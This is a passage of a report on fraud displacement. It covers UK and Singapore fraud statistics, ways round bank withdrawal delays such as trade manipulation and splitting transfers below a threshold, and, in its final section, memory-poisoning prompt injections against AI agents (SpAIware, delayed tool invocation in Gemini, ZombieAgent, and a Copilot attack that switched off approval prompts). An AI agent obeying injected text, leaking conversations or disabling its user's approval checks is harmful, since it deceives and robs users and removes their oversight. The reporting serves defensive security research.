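Jonathan Frost of BioCatch made a broader version of this claim, about banks' defences in general, when UK Finance published its figures for 2025. He said banks were beating traditional fraud, so criminals were "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people", and authorised losses were surging as a result. If delays in particular have this effect, takeover should fall after banks introduce them, and APP fraud should rise soon afterwards. Most of that rise should be in scams that a takeover gang could easily switch to.

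### Britain's takeover and APP losses

The closest British measure of takeover is remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into an account through online, phone or app banking and transfers money out. These are UK Finance's figures:

| Year | Remote banking losses | Remote banking cases | APP losses | APP cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £197.3m | 73,640 | £420.7m | 154,614 |
| 2021 | £199.5m | 88,450 | £583.2m | 195,996 |
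| 2022 | £163.1m | 47,473 | £485.2m | 207,372 |
| 2023 | £151.7m | 37,412 | £459.7m | 232,427 |
| 2024 | £143.5m | 33,788 | £484.0m | 231,474 |
| 2025 | £104.4m | 37,646 | £576.4m | 248,070 |

Whether the loss figures suggest displacement depends on the starting year. From 2020 to 2025, remote banking losses fell by £92.9 million and APP losses rose by £155.7 million, which looks like displacement. From 2021 to 2025, remote banking losses fell by about the same amount, £95.1 million, but APP losses also fell, by £6.8 million.

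Neither starting year is neutral, because APP losses jumped by £162.5 million between 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. That jump is larger than the whole net rise since 2020. Takeover losses also rose slightly that year, so criminals can't have been making up for a fall in takeover income.

The years after 2021 are more informative. Remote banking losses fell by £47.8 million in the first two years and £47.3 million in the next two. APP losses fell by £123.5 million in the first period, then rose by £116.7 million in the second. Takeover losses fell by about the same amount in both periods, so that decline is unlikely to be the main cause of either change in APP fraud.

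The value of attempted takeovers is a better test than losses, because displaced criminals stop trying to take over accounts. Prevented and successful remote banking fraud together totalled £565.0 million in 2021 and £337.2 million in 2022, a fall of 40%. APP losses also fell in 2022, by £98 million. The prevented amounts depend on how banks count a blocked attempt, but criminals seem to have given up on takeover fastest in a year when APP fraud was shrinking.

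The most recent figures fit the displacement claim better, and taken alone they would be reasonable grounds for suspecting displacement. In 2025, remote banking losses fell by 27% while APP losses rose by 19%. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose by another 22%, to £316 million, while all unauthorised losses fell by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

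### Which scams grew?

The APP total combines eight types of scam, and some would be much easier than others for a takeover gang to adopt.

| Losses by scam type | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or bank impersonation | £90.9m | £137.3m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £36.9m |
| Invoice and mandate | £68.8m | £56.7m | £41.3m |
| Fake chief executive | £4.8m | £12.7m | £5.6m |
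| Investment | £109.4m | £171.7m | £221.5m |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £64.1m | £118.1m |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.1m | £58.4m |
| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £39.2m |

Police and bank impersonation is the closest substitute for account takeover, because a thief can use the same stolen details to pose as the customer's bank. Losses from this scam have fallen every year since 2021, by 60% in total, and cases have fallen by 80%, from 29,406 to 6,016. If delays were pushing thieves from takeover to tricking owners into paying, the scam should have grown.

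Britain had about 50,800 fewer remote banking cases in 2025 than in 2021. Even if every police or bank impersonation case in 2025 had replaced an account takeover, those cases would account for only 12% of the fall. Some criminals may have switched methods and failed, which the count would miss, but the claim that they simply moved from takeovers to tricking owners into paying still looks wrong for Britain.

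The impersonation cases that remain involve larger losses. The average loss rose from about £4,700 in 2021 to £9,200 in 2025, and payments per case rose from 2.1 to 3.2. Perhaps bank warnings now stop the less convincing callers, and those who still succeed are better at persuading victims to keep paying.

Investment and purchase scams both reached record losses in 2025. They usually begin with an online advertisement or listing, and the criminal doesn't need access to the victim's account. A gang could still move its money and staff from phishing to fake investments without the change showing up in national totals. Police could check arrest records and seized phones for signs that the people running investment scams had previously stolen accounts.

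Banks' defences could be a simpler explanation for why impersonation scams shrank while investment scams grew, since this could have happened without any criminals switching from one to the other. UK Finance points out that name checks and payment warnings can help catch a payment that a criminal has redirected, such as a house deposit meant for a solicitor. They do less for victims of investment scams, who believe the payee is who they say they are and are likely to ignore a warning.

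### Takeover that moved somewhere else

Some thieves may have switched from taking over remote banking accounts to taking over card accounts. Losses from card account takeover, which UK Finance counts separately from remote banking, rose from £14.6 million in 2020 to £47.4 million in 2023, then fell to £37.8 million in 2025. The increase of £23.2 million from 2020 to 2025 equals a quarter of the fall in remote banking losses. This is a more natural switch for a thief with stolen personal details than learning to run a romance scam, although we can't tell from the figures whether the same thieves were involved.

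Within remote banking, losses through websites fell by £107.1 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses through mobile apps roughly doubled to £43.9 million. Customers moved to apps over the same period, so criminals may simply have followed them. Mobile cases reached a record 25,180 in 2025, but the average loss fell.

Other evidence suggests that takeover is still attractive to criminals. BioCatch's data shows phishing attempts up 140% in 2025, and the login details stolen through phishing are of little use for running a fake investment fund. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, received more than 220,000 reports for its fraud database in the first half of 2026, a record for the period. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. Cifas's members include phone companies and retailers as well as banks,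 so its count can rise even if bank account takeover falls.

Unauthorised fraud can also involve tricking the customer. Criminals often talk customers into revealing one-time codes, then use the codes to add a stolen card to a digital wallet. UK Finance counts this as unauthorised fraud because the criminal makes the payment. Comparing unauthorised fraud with APP fraud could therefore miss part of a shift towards manipulating people.

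### What have criminologists found?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in burglary, car crime and street crime. René Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies found some displacement in 33 and none in the other 22. No study found that displacement cancelled out the whole benefit.

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published a larger review of 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting. Those evaluations included 574 tests for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests. The opposite effect, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits because crime also falls outside the protected area, appeared in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall calculation, any displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime the measure had achieved.

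Account takeover and bank impersonation both fell in Britain, which resembles a diffusion of benefits. The two crimes share inputs, such as leaked personal data and forged text messages, so a measure that makes those harder to get or use would reduce both.

These reviews are a good reason to doubt that every prevented takeover becomes a scam, but their percentages may not carry over to online fraud. A fraudster can try another bank in minutes, without having to travel as a burglar does, but may need a different script, language skills or accomplices to change method. Evaluators of street crime can also look for displaced offences in the surrounding streets, while fraud researchers have no obvious place to look and could easily miss the offences that moved.

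### What else changed in Britain?

Delays were only one of many changes to British banking over these years. Banks introduced them at different times, which the annual figures don't show. Banks also strengthened the checks on logins and payments, which can stop a thief who has only a password, even without a delay. The clearest date is October 2024, when the law began to allow longer holds on suspicious payments. But that law was meant chiefly to protect tricked customers, so it would be an unlikely cause of a rise in APP fraud.

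Some of the increase in cases may come from more victims reporting, because the new refund rules, which also began in October 2024, gave them a better reason to. Purchase scams make up 71% of all APP cases, and their victims got back about 29% of their losses in 2020 and 78% in 2025. Someone who lost £60 on a fake concert ticket might not have bothered to tell the bank before. Britain's payment systems regulator, the PSR (2026), found that claims increased over the first 13 months of the rules and then steadied, and it saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious.

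Refund rules could also displace fraud, because they don't cover international transfers or transfers within the same bank. Banks have less financial reason to stop payments they won't have to refund, so criminals might prefer these routes. Which? (2026), a consumer organisation, drew attention to sharp increases in losses through both. Combined losses rose from £56.6 million in 2024 to £78.8 million in 2025, but this accounts for less than a quarter of the £92.4 million increase in APP losses that year.

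Whether losses have recently risen or fallen depends on how they are counted. Frontier Economics found a 21% fall in Faster Payments losses, equivalent to £73 million a year according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). But UK Finance recorded a 20% rise in losses through the same payment system in 2025.

The main reason seems to be how each series dates a scam. The PSR explains that Frontier used the date of the payment, while UK Finance uses the date when the bank closes the claim. If a victim invested in a fake fund in early 2024 and the bank closed the claim in 2025, Frontier would count the loss in 2024 and UK Finance would count it in 2025. According to UK Finance, Frontier also compared the first year of the rules with April to December 2023. UK Finance argues that payment dates alone give an incomplete picture, which is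 a fair criticism because recent payments include scams that the victims haven't discovered yet. But closing dates can make an old wave of fraud look new. For a study of delays, the payment date is much more useful, as long as researchers wait for the late reports.

Revisions can reverse a trend too. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported that APP cases fell by 20% in 2024, with losses of just over £450 million. UK Finance's 2026 report puts the 2024 losses at £484.0 million and shows almost no fall in cases. The revision turned a slight fall in APP losses in 2024 into a 5% rise.

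Other countries' total fraud losses can't show whether criminals moved from account takeover to tricking owners into paying. In Ireland, for example, losses to payment fraud rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). A useful European comparison would need separate figures for each type of fraud, before and after banks introduced delays.

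### Did victims in Singapore start paying scammers themselves?

Singapore is a better place to look because its delays have known starting dates. The share of reported scams in which victims transferred the money themselves shows no clear trend. It was 82.4% in 2024 and 81.8% in 2025. The Singapore Police Force gives a figure of 78.8% for the first half of 2025, and the annual total implies about 85% for the second half. In the first half of 2026 the share was 80.8%, two percentage points higher than a year earlier.

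The number of cases is more helpful than the share. Self-effected cases fell 28%, from about 42,400 in 2024 to 30,500 in 2025, and all other scams fell 25%, from about 9,100 to 6,800. If criminals had been switching from one type to the other, one should have grown as the other shrank.

All of these figures come from at least two years after the 12-hour token wait began in January 2022, so they can't show its initial effect. Total scam cases rose by 33% in 2022, but this is weak evidence of displacement because they had risen faster, by 53%, in 2021, before the wait began.

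Government impersonation scams are Singapore's nearest equivalent to the fake fraud investigator. According to the Singapore Police Force, cases rose from 1,504 in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, and losses rose by 60.5% to S$242.9 million. In the first half of 2026, losses were S$90.8 million, 31.7% less than in the same period a year earlier.

The 24-hour hold on large outflows probably did not cause the 2025 surge, because losses peaked before the hold began in October 2025. Losses were S$132.9 million in the first half of 2025, about S$110 million in the second half and S$90.8 million in the first half of 2026.

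The hold may have contributed to the later decline. Scams with losses of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5% in the first half of 2026, compared with 14.4% for all scams, as would be expected if a rule aimed at large outflows were working. But Singapore was also blocking scam calls, ordering Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation, and restricting the bank accounts of people who had moved money for scammers. Any of these measures could have stopped large scams as well as small ones.

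One increase may be displacement. The October 2025 rule covers personal accounts, and losses from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a supplier or a boss, almost tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. But these losses vary a lot from year to year, and a single case can produce an increase this large. In 2024, one company sent S$57.2 million to a fraudulent account in Timor-Leste.

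### Cash, gold and watches

Singapore's police have also seen scammers ask for money in forms that a hold on digital transfers doesn't cover. Victims of government impersonation scams have deposited cash into scammers' accounts at cash machines. Others have handed cash or gold to a courier, or bought luxury watches to hand over. Some gave the courier a bank card and told the scammer the PIN. Victims of investment scams have also handed over cash and valuables that they thought they were investing.

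This is better evidence of displacement than the national totals, because the scam stays the same and only the way of collecting the money changes. A victim who believes a fake police officer can hand over gold the same afternoon, while a large transfer might be delayed until the next day. If police don't count cash handovers as self-effected transfers, a move to cash would also lower that share, even though victims would still be giving the money away themselves.

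But it isn't clear that holds caused the shift to cash and gold. The Singapore Police Force called it a continuing trend in August 2026 and didn't say how many victims paid this way or how much they lost. Cash and gold also appeal to criminals because police can't freeze them in a bank account. The police froze more than S$97.7 million in scam losses in the first half of 2026, so scammers have a good reason to avoid banks even without a delay.

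Switching to cash also makes the crime harder and riskier. Someone has to collect the money in person, and since the end of December 2025 people who launder scam proceeds in Singapore have risked caning as well as prison. A courier can visit only a few homes in a day, fewer than the number of accounts a scammer abroad can empty in that time. A delay that forces criminals to use couriers may prevent a lot of fraud, even if some victims still lose their savings.

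Cryptocurrency's share of Singapore's scam losses fell from 23% in the first half of 2025 to 16% a year later, although it would seem an easier alternative to banks. These figures exclude bank transfers to fake cryptocurrency platforms, but the fall is evidence against a general shift from banks to cryptocurrency.

### How could a study isolate the effect of delays?

Researchers could compare banks that introduced the same delay at different times. When DBS widened its 12-hour wait in March 2026, for example, OCBC and UOB already had similar waits. Researchers could measure how takeover and impersonation scams changed at DBS and subtract the change at the other two banks over the same months. Most national events, such as a police operation or a new advertising campaign, would affect all three banks and so largely cancel out. But thieves who gave up on DBS might have moved to OCBC or UOB,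 which would exaggerate the benefit of the delay, so researchers would need to check whether fraud rose at those banks.

The October 2025 rule allows another comparison because it applies only to accounts with at least S$50,000. Customers with S$49,000 and S$51,000 are probably very similar, but only the second group gets the hold. If the second group suffers fewer takeovers than the first and no more scams, there is little sign that criminals are switching to scams. The study should also count cash handovers and losses from the customers' other accounts, since criminals could have taken the money in those ways instead.

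A randomised trial would be stronger still. A bank could apply a new delay to a random half of its customers and keep all its other protections for everyone. The trial would have to be large, and the choice of outcome would matter greatly. Suppose each group has a million customers, and 500 in the group without the delay suffer a takeover in a year. Suppose the delay cuts this to 250 in the other group, but half of the thieves it stops go on to trick the owner, creating 125 extra scams.

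If APP fraud is as common relative to takeover as it was in Britain in 2025, each group would have about 3,300 APP cases even if no thieves switched. The two groups would typically differ by about 80 cases by chance, so an extra 125 could easily go unnoticed. But each group would have only about 80 cases of police or bank impersonation, so if the displaced thieves used that scam, the rise to about 205 would be hard to miss. The trial would also need to follow customers for a year or two after the last payment, because some victims take that long to realise what has happened.

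Even this trial would miss part of the effect, because thieves wouldn't know in advance which customers had the delay. The trial would measure only what they do after running into it. A gang that hears every account now has a delay might abandon account takeover and set up a fake investment fund, whose victims could be customers of any bank. To detect that, researchers would have to compare countries that introduced delays at different times, using fraud figures compiled with the same definitions and methods.

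## Can a thief take the money through an action that is not delayed?

A thief who runs into a delay can try an action that isn't delayed instead of giving up on the account or phoning its owner. Most accounts allow many actions, and a delay usually covers only a few of them. If withdrawals have to wait but trades don't, the thief can try to trade the owner's money away. The fifth condition then fails, because an undelayed route gives the thief much the same gain.

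A thief can take money through trading by making a hijacked account buy the thief's own shares at an inflated price. Say a thief buys 100,000 shares in an obscure company at ¥100 each, then uses the hijacked account to buy them at an average of ¥200. The thief makes ¥10 million, and the account's owner has paid ¥20 million for shares that will be worth about ¥10 million once the price falls back. These trades don't trigger a delay on withdrawals because no money is withdrawn from the hijacked account.

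### Binance, March 2018

Hackers tried this at Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, on 7 March 2018. Binance (2018) said the next day that the hackers had been collecting customers' login details since about early January. The heaviest phishing was around 22 February and used web addresses that differed from binance.com only by a dot under each of two letters.

In each account they got into, the hackers created a trading API key, which lets software place orders for the customer, and then left the account alone. Many of the victims reportedly used two-factor login, but according to the security company Bitdefender, each code was valid for about 30 seconds, long enough for the hackers to use a phished code to create a key. Like a payee added in advance, the key was in place before any money went missing.

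The trading took two minutes. The hackers used the keys to buy Viacoin (VIA), a thinly traded coin, with the victims' bitcoin, which pushed up VIA's price. Meanwhile, they sold VIA at the peak price from 31 accounts they had stocked with it beforehand. They immediately tried to withdraw the bitcoin from those accounts.

By then the abnormal trading had triggered Binance's automatic risk system, which halted all withdrawals. None of the hackers' requests went through, and Binance also froze the VIA they had deposited, so they lost money on the attack.

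The halt kept the bitcoin on the exchange, but it came too late to stop the trades. Some hijacked accounts had bought VIA or other coins from uninvolved traders. Binance said it couldn't reverse those trades because the hackers weren't on the other side of them. It didn't say how many customers this affected or how much they lost.

An early report, *'All Funds Are Safe'* (2018), said that Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced late on 7 March that the exchange had reversed all the irregular trades. Binance's written statement that some trades were not reversed is more believable, since the exchange had no reason to invent losses for its own customers. Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018) also reported a few days later that some trades had not been reversed.

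Binance held both the victims' accounts and the hackers', so it could stop the hackers from withdrawing the money even though it had missed the weeks of preparation. A bank or broker that holds only the victim's account can't block withdrawals from the thief's account.

### Japan's brokerage takeovers

Thieves used the same basic method on a much larger scale against customers of Japanese brokers in 2025. They typically sold the shares in a hijacked account and used the proceeds to buy shares in small companies, in Japan or abroad, which the victim was left holding. According to *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May* (Kirui, 2025), these were illiquid shares that the thieves already owned.

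Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA, 金融庁) publishes monthly counts of unauthorized access and unauthorized trades on online trading services. The table combines its *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026), which runs to June 2026, with the 13 November update in 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件 前月の3件から急増、売却額は約48億円* (2026).

| Period | Unauthorised logins | Logins that led to trades | Sales | Purchases |
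|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 144 | 69 | ¥0.2bn | ¥0.08bn |
| March 2025 | 2,321 | 935 | ¥17.5bn | ¥14.7bn |
| April 2025 | 5,490 | 3,033 | ¥162.5bn | ¥142.3bn |
| May 2025 | 3,404 | 2,440 | ¥115.1bn | ¥103.2bn |
| December 2025 | 382 | 116 | ¥2.3bn | ¥1.9bn |
| September 2026 | 43 | 3 | ¥0.2bn | 0 |
| October 2026 | 168 | 139 | ¥4.8bn | ¥3.2bn |
| January 2025 to October 2026 | 19,427 | 10,782 | ¥441.9bn | ¥386.9bn |

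Sales averaged about ¥41 million for each login that led to trades, but the average loss was probably much lower. A thief who trades repeatedly in one account adds to the trading totals each time, and victims keep whatever the purchased shares are still worth.

More than half of the 2025 cases occurred in April and May. Many thieves phished passwords and one-time codes through fake websites, as in the OCBC thefts. The FSA, the police and the brokers' association have since pressed all online brokers to require logins that resist phishing, such as passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key. That may be why cases fell so much by the summer of 2026. But October's 139 cases were the most since February, and the FSA did not explain the increase.

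Thieves also changed targets. The number of brokers affected rose from 10 in April 2025 to 16 in May, while the number of cases fell. Kirui reports that the regulator believed attackers were moving from large firms to smaller ones, which may have weaker security.

These figures are strong evidence that thieves can profit from an account without withdrawing anything from it, but much weaker evidence that obstacles to withdrawal drove thieves to trading. The FSA advises customers to turn on extra checks for withdrawals and for changes to the bank account that receives them, so withdrawing money may well have been harder. But thieves could have preferred trading anyway, because the proceeds look like ordinary investment profits.

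### Adding a stolen card to a phone

A thief who can't transfer money out of a bank account may still be able to spend it in shops. The Singapore Police Force describes fake courier messages that ask for card details to pay a small redelivery fee. In some cases in the first half of 2026, criminals then used the victim's one-time code to add the card to Google Pay or Apple Pay on their own phones. Singapore's half-of-balance rule applies to transactions made through a bank's app or website, so it appears not to cover shop payments made this way.

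The police don't say how often this happens. Many phishing cases in the first half of 2025 involved unauthorised card transactions of some kind, according to Fintech News Singapore. But a card has a spending limit, and the thief has to resell whatever they buy with it. Phishing losses in Singapore fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million a year later, so card purchases can't have replaced much of the money phishers stopped getting in other ways.

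DBS makes customers switch on a setting in the banking app before they can add a card to a phone wallet, and the setting turns itself off after 10 minutes. That should stop a thief who has only the card details and a code. The setting gives less protection against a caller who can talk the customer into switching it on.

### Staying below the threshold

A thief can also make ordinary transfers that are too small to trigger a hold. The half-of-balance rule counts the total over 24 hours, so splitting one large payment into ten on the same afternoon still triggers a hold, but spreading the payments over several days avoids it.

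The rule covers only outflows of more than 50% of an account's balance, so a thief could send exactly half without triggering it. Banks apply the rule in slightly different ways, but if a bank compares each day's transfers with the balance at the start of that day, a thief could send S$100,000 from a S$200,000 account in one day.

| Hours since first transfer | Balance | Largest transfer without a hold | Amount left |
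|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S$200,000 | S$100,000 | S$100,000 |
| 24 | S$100,000 | S$50,000 | S$50,000 |
| 48 | S$50,000 | S$25,000 | S$25,000 |
| 72 | S$25,000 | S$25,000 | 0 |

Once the balance falls below the rule's S$50,000 floor, the thief can take everything that is left. For a starting balance *B*, this takes *k* days, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which *B*/2^k is less than S$50,000. Doubling the balance therefore gives the owner only one more day. An account with S$1 million would last five days. DollarsAndSense's *How Long Will It Take To Transfer S$1 million*, written for honest savers, also found that moving that much takes at least a few days.

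The extra days help only if the owner notices the theft. If the owner gets no alert and checks the account about once a week, at random times, the thief would take about S$178,000 on average. If the first transfer also triggers an alert, and the owner acts on it in time nine times out of ten, the average falls to about S$108,000. Without the rule, the thief might take the whole S$200,000 before the same alert arrived. In practice, the bank's daily transfer limit or its other fraud checks might stop the first S$100,000 too.

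An impatient thief could send the first half, immediately request the rest and hope that nobody cancels it during the hold. But the rule would then hold the owner's own payments too, even small ones, giving the owner a good reason to check the account. Staying below the threshold takes two days longer but avoids alerting the owner this way.

### Passing on other people's money

A hijacked account can be useful even to a thief who takes none of the owner's savings. Criminals need accounts to receive stolen money and move it on. They often use money mules, people who let them use their accounts, but a hijacked account could serve the same purpose, and it has an innocent owner with years of ordinary transactions. Money stolen from someone else would arrive and leave on the same day, leaving the owner's balance unchanged.

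Existing delays would catch some of this. If S$60,000 passes through an account containing S$1,000, nearly everything leaves, so a bank that includes the new money in the balance would hold or reject the payment under the half-of-balance rule. The rule wouldn't apply to S$30,000 passing through an account that already contains S$100,000, because less than a third of the balance leaves. A wait on new payees would also give the original victim's bank more time to ask for the money back.

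It is unclear how common this is. Singapore's police investigated more than 2,900 money mules and scammers in the first half of 2026, but they don't say how many of the accounts were hijacked. They counted 391 reported cases in which scammers used compromised WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money. Delaying the owners' bank payments would have made no difference, because the money belonged to the contacts.

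### What should a delay cover?

Institutions usually delay a specific list of actions, as DBS does with its 12-hour wait. Such a list is easy to program and to explain to customers, but a thief only has to find a profitable action that isn't on it. It would be safer to delay any action that takes value out of the owner's control.

The half-of-balance rule comes closer to this because it measures how much money leaves, whoever receives it, but it still excludes cash and some bill payments.

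It is also hard to say exactly when value has left someone's control. In the example of the obscure shares, if the latest price is ¥200, the hijacked account still appears to contain ¥20 million just after the purchase, so a broker that compared its value before and after the trade would see no loss. The loss becomes visible only when the price falls, after the thief has been paid.

The answer also depends on whether theft means taking money out of the exchange's control or only out of the customer's. Binance could say that "no funds have been stolen" because the hackers took nothing off the exchange, but customers had still lost bitcoin to strangers.

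A broker could avoid these problems by delaying every trade, but most investors would not accept this. Someone trying to sell in a falling market can't wait 24 hours. The Association of Banks in Singapore warns that even the hold on bank transfers can leave customers with late fees on share purchases.

A narrower rule seems more promising. A broker could hold an order when someone logs in from a new device, sells most of the portfolio and then tries to buy a large part of a small company's usual daily volume. Few honest customers do all of this within an hour, so the broker could phone every customer whose order it held. Thieves would probably respond by spreading the purchases across more accounts. If 50 hijacked accounts each bought 2% of the daily volume, each order would look modest, and the broker would have to add them together to see the pattern. If the accounts were at ten different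 brokers, the number affected in October 2026, perhaps only the stock exchange or a regulator could do that in time.

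## How can an injected instruction stay in an AI agent and act later?

The thieves described so far had to get into an account or talk to its owner. An attacker who targets an AI agent may only need to send an email that the agent will read.

An injected instruction can stay in an AI agent through memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets text into the agent's persistent memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this on email assistants that keep notes between conversations. In their main example, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant saves it. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. This resembles the supplier fraud in which a business itself updates the supplier's bank details, but here the assistant makes the change and the user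 may never hear about it.

### From reading to acting

The attack begins when the agent reads outside content, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The user doesn't have to be present. The assistants that Torres and colleagues studied start work whenever an email or invitation arrives or a scheduled event comes due. A language model receives its user's instructions and the outside text in one stream, and can't reliably identify which parts it should follow.

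Something must then save the injected text where the agent will read it again. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compares two common designs. In one, the model decides to save a note, while in the other, a separate program goes through the conversation afterwards and picks out what to keep. A safeguard that monitors only the model's actions would miss what the separate program saves. In both designs, the attacker needs access only to something the agent reads, not to the memory.

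After that, the user closes the conversation and no longer sees the original content. What remains may look like an ordinary fact about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues give two examples, a preference for a brand of drink and a wish to have exported files uploaded to a particular address. The second could leak documents for months.

Later, the user asks for something related and the system retrieves the note. Many systems choose which notes to retrieve by comparing the meaning of the request with that of each stored note. The attacker can't see the request, but can guess what users tend to ask and word the note to resemble it, as both research teams did.

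Finally, the agent has to act on the note. The attack fails if any stage fails, so for a single later conversation:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

A stored note can get many chances to work. If an agent retrieved a planted note and acted on it in only 5% of later conversations, and those conversations were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 conversations would be about 92%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a note that fails once is likely to fail again. Still, the stored note gets repeated chances without extra work from the attacker, while an ordinary prompt injection gets only one chance each time the agent reads it.

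### Where the text can stay

| Place | What brings the text back | Where the user could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | Every new conversation, or a related request | The agent's memory settings |
| Document store | A search that matches the text | The document, unless the text is hidden |
| Configuration file | Starting the program or opening the project | The file, compared with an older copy |
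| Scheduled task | The clock | The list of scheduled tasks |
| Inbox or calendar | A question about messages or meetings | The message, unless the text is hidden |

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides persistence into two kinds. Text in a document, email or calendar entry is "retrieval-dependent", because it does nothing until the agent fetches it. Text in a memory that the system loads into every conversation is "retrieval-independent", which the paper considers the stronger kind because the text is guaranteed to come back. That guarantee holds for some assistants, but others search their memory for related notes, so text stored there is closer to retrieval-dependent. Even when a note loads every time, the model may not follow it.

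The inbox is the easiest place for an attacker to store an instruction, because the mail provider keeps the message and the agent doesn't have to save anything. In the Morris II demonstration of 2024, researchers sent an email assistant a message with hidden instructions that made it copy them into its outgoing mail, where other people's assistants could read them. In GeminiJack, a 2025 attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, an attacker only had to share a document or calendar invitation to plant the instructions.

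Configuration files matter most for coding agents, because these agents can often edit the files that control them. In a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, injected text made Copilot change a settings file so that it stopped asking the user to approve its commands. A thief who has taken over a bank account gains something similar by switching off transaction notifications.

A scheduled task is the only one of these places that can trigger an injected instruction at a set time. An attacker who could get an agent to create one wouldn't need the user to ask for anything. But Brodt and colleagues classified none of the 36 attacks they collected as having this type of persistence, so for now the danger is inferred from what agents can do.

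The same text can also be in both a suspicious email and a note that the agent made from it. Deleting only the email leaves the note, much as changing a password leaves a thief's payee on the account. If someone deletes only the note, the agent can read the email again and save the note again.

### Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT

In May 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside content could write to ChatGPT's new memory feature. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes. A Google document and an uploaded image both worked. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything when it read a web page, but he found two workarounds that sometimes worked. He could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

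ChatGPT displayed a short "Memory updated" notice when this happened. The notice is easy to ignore, like a bank's alert about a new payee. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger then used the same weakness in a more damaging attack, which he called SpAIware. A web page planted a memory that told ChatGPT to send everything the user typed, and every reply, to his server. ChatGPT did this by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. The instruction carried over into every new conversation.

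OpenAI had known about the image trick since April 2023 and partly blocked it in the web version that December, but the Mac app came out later without the protection. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI stopped the leak in the Mac app in September 2024, but a web page or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

The next month, Rehberger demonstrated a version in which the planted memory made ChatGPT keep checking a web page for new instructions. Brodt and colleagues identify it as the first attack to control an assistant remotely in this way. The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what the agent should do, and could leave the memory in place until there is something worth stealing.

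### Delayed tool use in Gemini

Unlike ChatGPT, Google's Gemini generally wouldn't use sensitive tools, such as the one that writes to memory, while processing content from outside. Rehberger got around this defence by making the instruction conditional. Embrace The Red introduced the idea in *Google Gemini* in early 2024 and applied it to memory a year later in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

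In the later demonstration, a user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini add to the summary a condition about the user's next reply and a harmless question that invites a reply. When the user gives an ordinary one-word answer, Gemini treats it as a request to save the attacker's false facts. The user has unknowingly approved the save, somewhat like a bank customer who confirms a held payment after a caller gives a false explanation for it.

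Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. That was defensible at the time, because the demonstration stored only a silly nickname and a false age, Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information, and the feature was limited to paying subscribers. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, objects that the trigger words come up in nearly every conversation, which is a good argument against the likelihood rating. The impact depends on what the assistant can do, and has grown as assistants have gained access to email and payments.

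Techzine reports that Google dealt with earlier attacks of this type by limiting Gemini's ability to display links, which attackers had used to get data out. Google did nothing further about the underlying problem once there was no known way left to steal data.

OpenAI and Google therefore blocked the known ways to send stolen data out, but left the injection itself possible. This helps against spying, but much less against fraud. An attacker who plants a false bank account number in an agent's memory doesn't need to extract any data, because the loss occurs when the user asks the agent to pay the bill.

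Later research suggests that the problem lasted. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some of the attacks poisoned the assistants' permanent memory. In January 2026, the security company Radware described ZombieAgent, an attack that planted rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory and ran them every time someone used the agent. OpenAI had patched it 19 months after Rehberger's first report, on 16 December 2025 according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

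### Persistence and delayed triggers

Persistence means that the planted text survives. A delayed trigger is a later event or request that makes the instruction take effect. Similarly, if a thief leaves a payee on a bank account and waits until the owner sells a house, the payee persists and the sale is the trigger.

Persistence and waiting for a trigger can occur separately in an attack. SpAIware persisted but began copying conversations immediately. Rehberger's first Gemini attack waited for the user's next message but existed only within that conversation. His later attack used a trigger to achieve persistence, because the user's reply caused Gemini to save the memory.

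In *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), a single email plants a memory in the agent that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as their finances. This combination of a planted memory and a trigger would probably suit a thief best. The agent behaves normally until the trigger, so the user has little reason to look for the memory.

| | Acts immediately | Waits for a condition |
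|---|---|---|
| Ends with the conversation | Ordinary prompt injection | Rehberger's first Gemini attack |
| Survives into later conversations | SpAIware | Trojan Hippo |

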